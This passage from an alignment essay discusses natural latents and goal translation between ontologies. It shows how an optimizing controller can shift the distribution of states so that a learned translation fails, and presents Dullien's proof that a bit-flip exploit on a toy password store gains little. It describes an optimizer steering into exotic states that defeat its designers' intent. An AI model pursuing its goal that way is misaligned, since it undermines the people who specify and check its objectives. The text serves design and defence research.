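The result still holds with small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits of remaining uncertainty. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch predicts the majority in the first with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Their theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

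This is relevant to de Blanc's problem of translating a goal from one ontology to another. If the old concept was a natural latent, and the new theory makes the same predictions about the two parts and fully explains how they are related, then the new theory contains the old concept. Designers would not have to rely on a fitting procedure to find a map between the two ontologies.

Redundancy also suggests a better goal for the room. In the split room, the average temperature can't be inferred from either half alone, so it is no longer redundant. The goal "any part of the room, measured alone, is at 20 °C" would exclude that room. But many things people care about are local, such as a gas leak at one pipe joint or a letter in one drawer, and may leave no trace in the rest of the room. Redundancy also doesn't determine which natural latents belong in a goal. In well-mixed air, the carbon monoxide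 level can be measured from any chunk as well as the temperature can, but the original goal includes only the temperature.

The guarantee also assumes a fixed distribution, which an optimizer can change. Take a simplified room in which each half is either warm or cold, with equal probability, and the halves differ with probability p. Alice's latent is the state of the left half and Bob's is the state of the right half. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent after someone learns Bob's is

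−p·log2 p − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p).

| What determines the rooms | p | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distribution | 1 in a million | 0.00002 bits |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01, at worst | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits |
| Optimizer that splits half the rooms | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Optimizer that splits every room | 1 | 0 bits |

In the third row, Alice can learn nothing from Bob's latent. In the last row, each half again determines the other, and Wentworth and Lorell's conditions hold exactly. But the natural latent is now which half is warm, and Alice's "warm" corresponds to Bob's "cold". If the agents keep using the translation they worked out in ordinary rooms, they will be wrong every time. The theorem applies to each distribution separately, so a translation that works under one may fail under another.

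The second row shows how two constraints can support each other. Unlike an ordinary maximizer, a quantilizer can make split rooms at most 100 times as common as they are under its base distribution, so the old translation remains accurate if split rooms are very rare under that distribution.

### Proof that the gap is harmless

All these methods are meant to keep the optimizer away from exotic realizations, but one can also build a system in which reaching them does no harm. Dullien proves this is possible for a small program, the machine that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs.

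An attacker who doesn't know a password should have no better way to get the secret than guessing. Each password is a 32-bit number, so n outputs from the machine should reveal the secret with probability at most n/2^32. Dullien then lets the attacker pause the program once, at any moment, and flip any single bit in memory, except in seven cells that stand for the processor's registers.

Dullien writes two versions of the program. The first stores the pairs in a *flat array*, a row of slots that it searches from the beginning each time. The second stores them in a *linked list*, where each entry also holds the address of the next, so the program can skip empty slots.

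The linked list is exploitable. The attacker stores a few pairs so that one of them lies just before the defender's, then flips a bit in an address so that it points one cell too far along. The program now reads three cells as one misaligned record: the attacker's secret, the address stored after it, and the defender's password. It treats the attacker's secret as the record's password, so when the attacker sends that secret, the program deletes the record and overwrites the defender's password with an address that the attacker knows. The attacker then sends that address as a password and receives the defender's secret.

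For the flat array, Dullien shows that an attacker without the bit flip could get the same information with at most 10,000 extra steps. A flip can have only five kinds of effect:

| Effect of the flip | Resulting state | How an attacker without the flip gets as much |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a stored password | Sane | Withdraws the pair and stores it under the new password |
| Changes a stored secret | Sane | Withdraws the pair and stores it with the new secret |
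| Turns a password into 0 | Sane | Withdraws the pair |
| Makes two stored passwords equal | Weird | Uses an unused password in place of the second copy |
| Turns a secret into 0 | Weird | Sends an invalid request, which also returns 0 |

An attacker has to know a pair's password to withdraw it. Flipping a bit in an unknown password only turns it into another unknown password. The 10,000 steps are enough for the attacker to place a pair in a particular slot, which can require filling up to 4,999 other slots with dummy pairs and emptying them afterwards.

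An attacker who gets n outputs with the flip therefore does no better than one who gets n + 10,000 outputs without it. For a million outputs, the chance of success rises from 0.0233% to at most 0.0235%. Dullien concludes that the flip gives an advantage of less than one bit, which means it can't double the attacker's chance. This follows from the argument only when n is at least 10,000. For shorter attacks, the bound allows the chance to more than double, but it stays below one in 200,000.

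The program can still enter weird states, but the proof shows that an attacker gains nothing useful from them. The flat array makes the program slower, because it may have to check all 5,000 slots on every request.

This success depends on the program being small and regular. The toy computer has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, so the attacker can choose from about 2.1 million bits at any moment. The proof reduces these to five cases because every slot in the array works the same way and no cell points to another. Dullien does not prove the lemma that lists the five cases, since readers can check it against about 45 lines of code. The proof does not cover an attacker who can flip two bits and so has about 2.2 trillion pairs to choose from.

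Larger programs have far more ways to enter a weird state, and each gives the attacker an unfamiliar machine to program. Dullien describes several faults that much of the security community believed nobody could exploit until someone did, including random bit flips caused by faulty memory hardware. A proof also needs an exact statement of what must never happen, such as "Nobody obtains a secret without its password." No comparable statement exists for a comfortable room or a satisfied customer.

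The heating controller is also much less restricted than Dullien's attacker, since it can act every night and on anything connected to it. Designers can still choose a simpler system with fewer states to exploit, as with the flat array. The electric heater costs 2 more a night than gas, but it has no flue, so nobody has to analyse the positions of a damper or the contents of a chimney. Its own hazards, such as an overloaded cable, would still need similar analysis.
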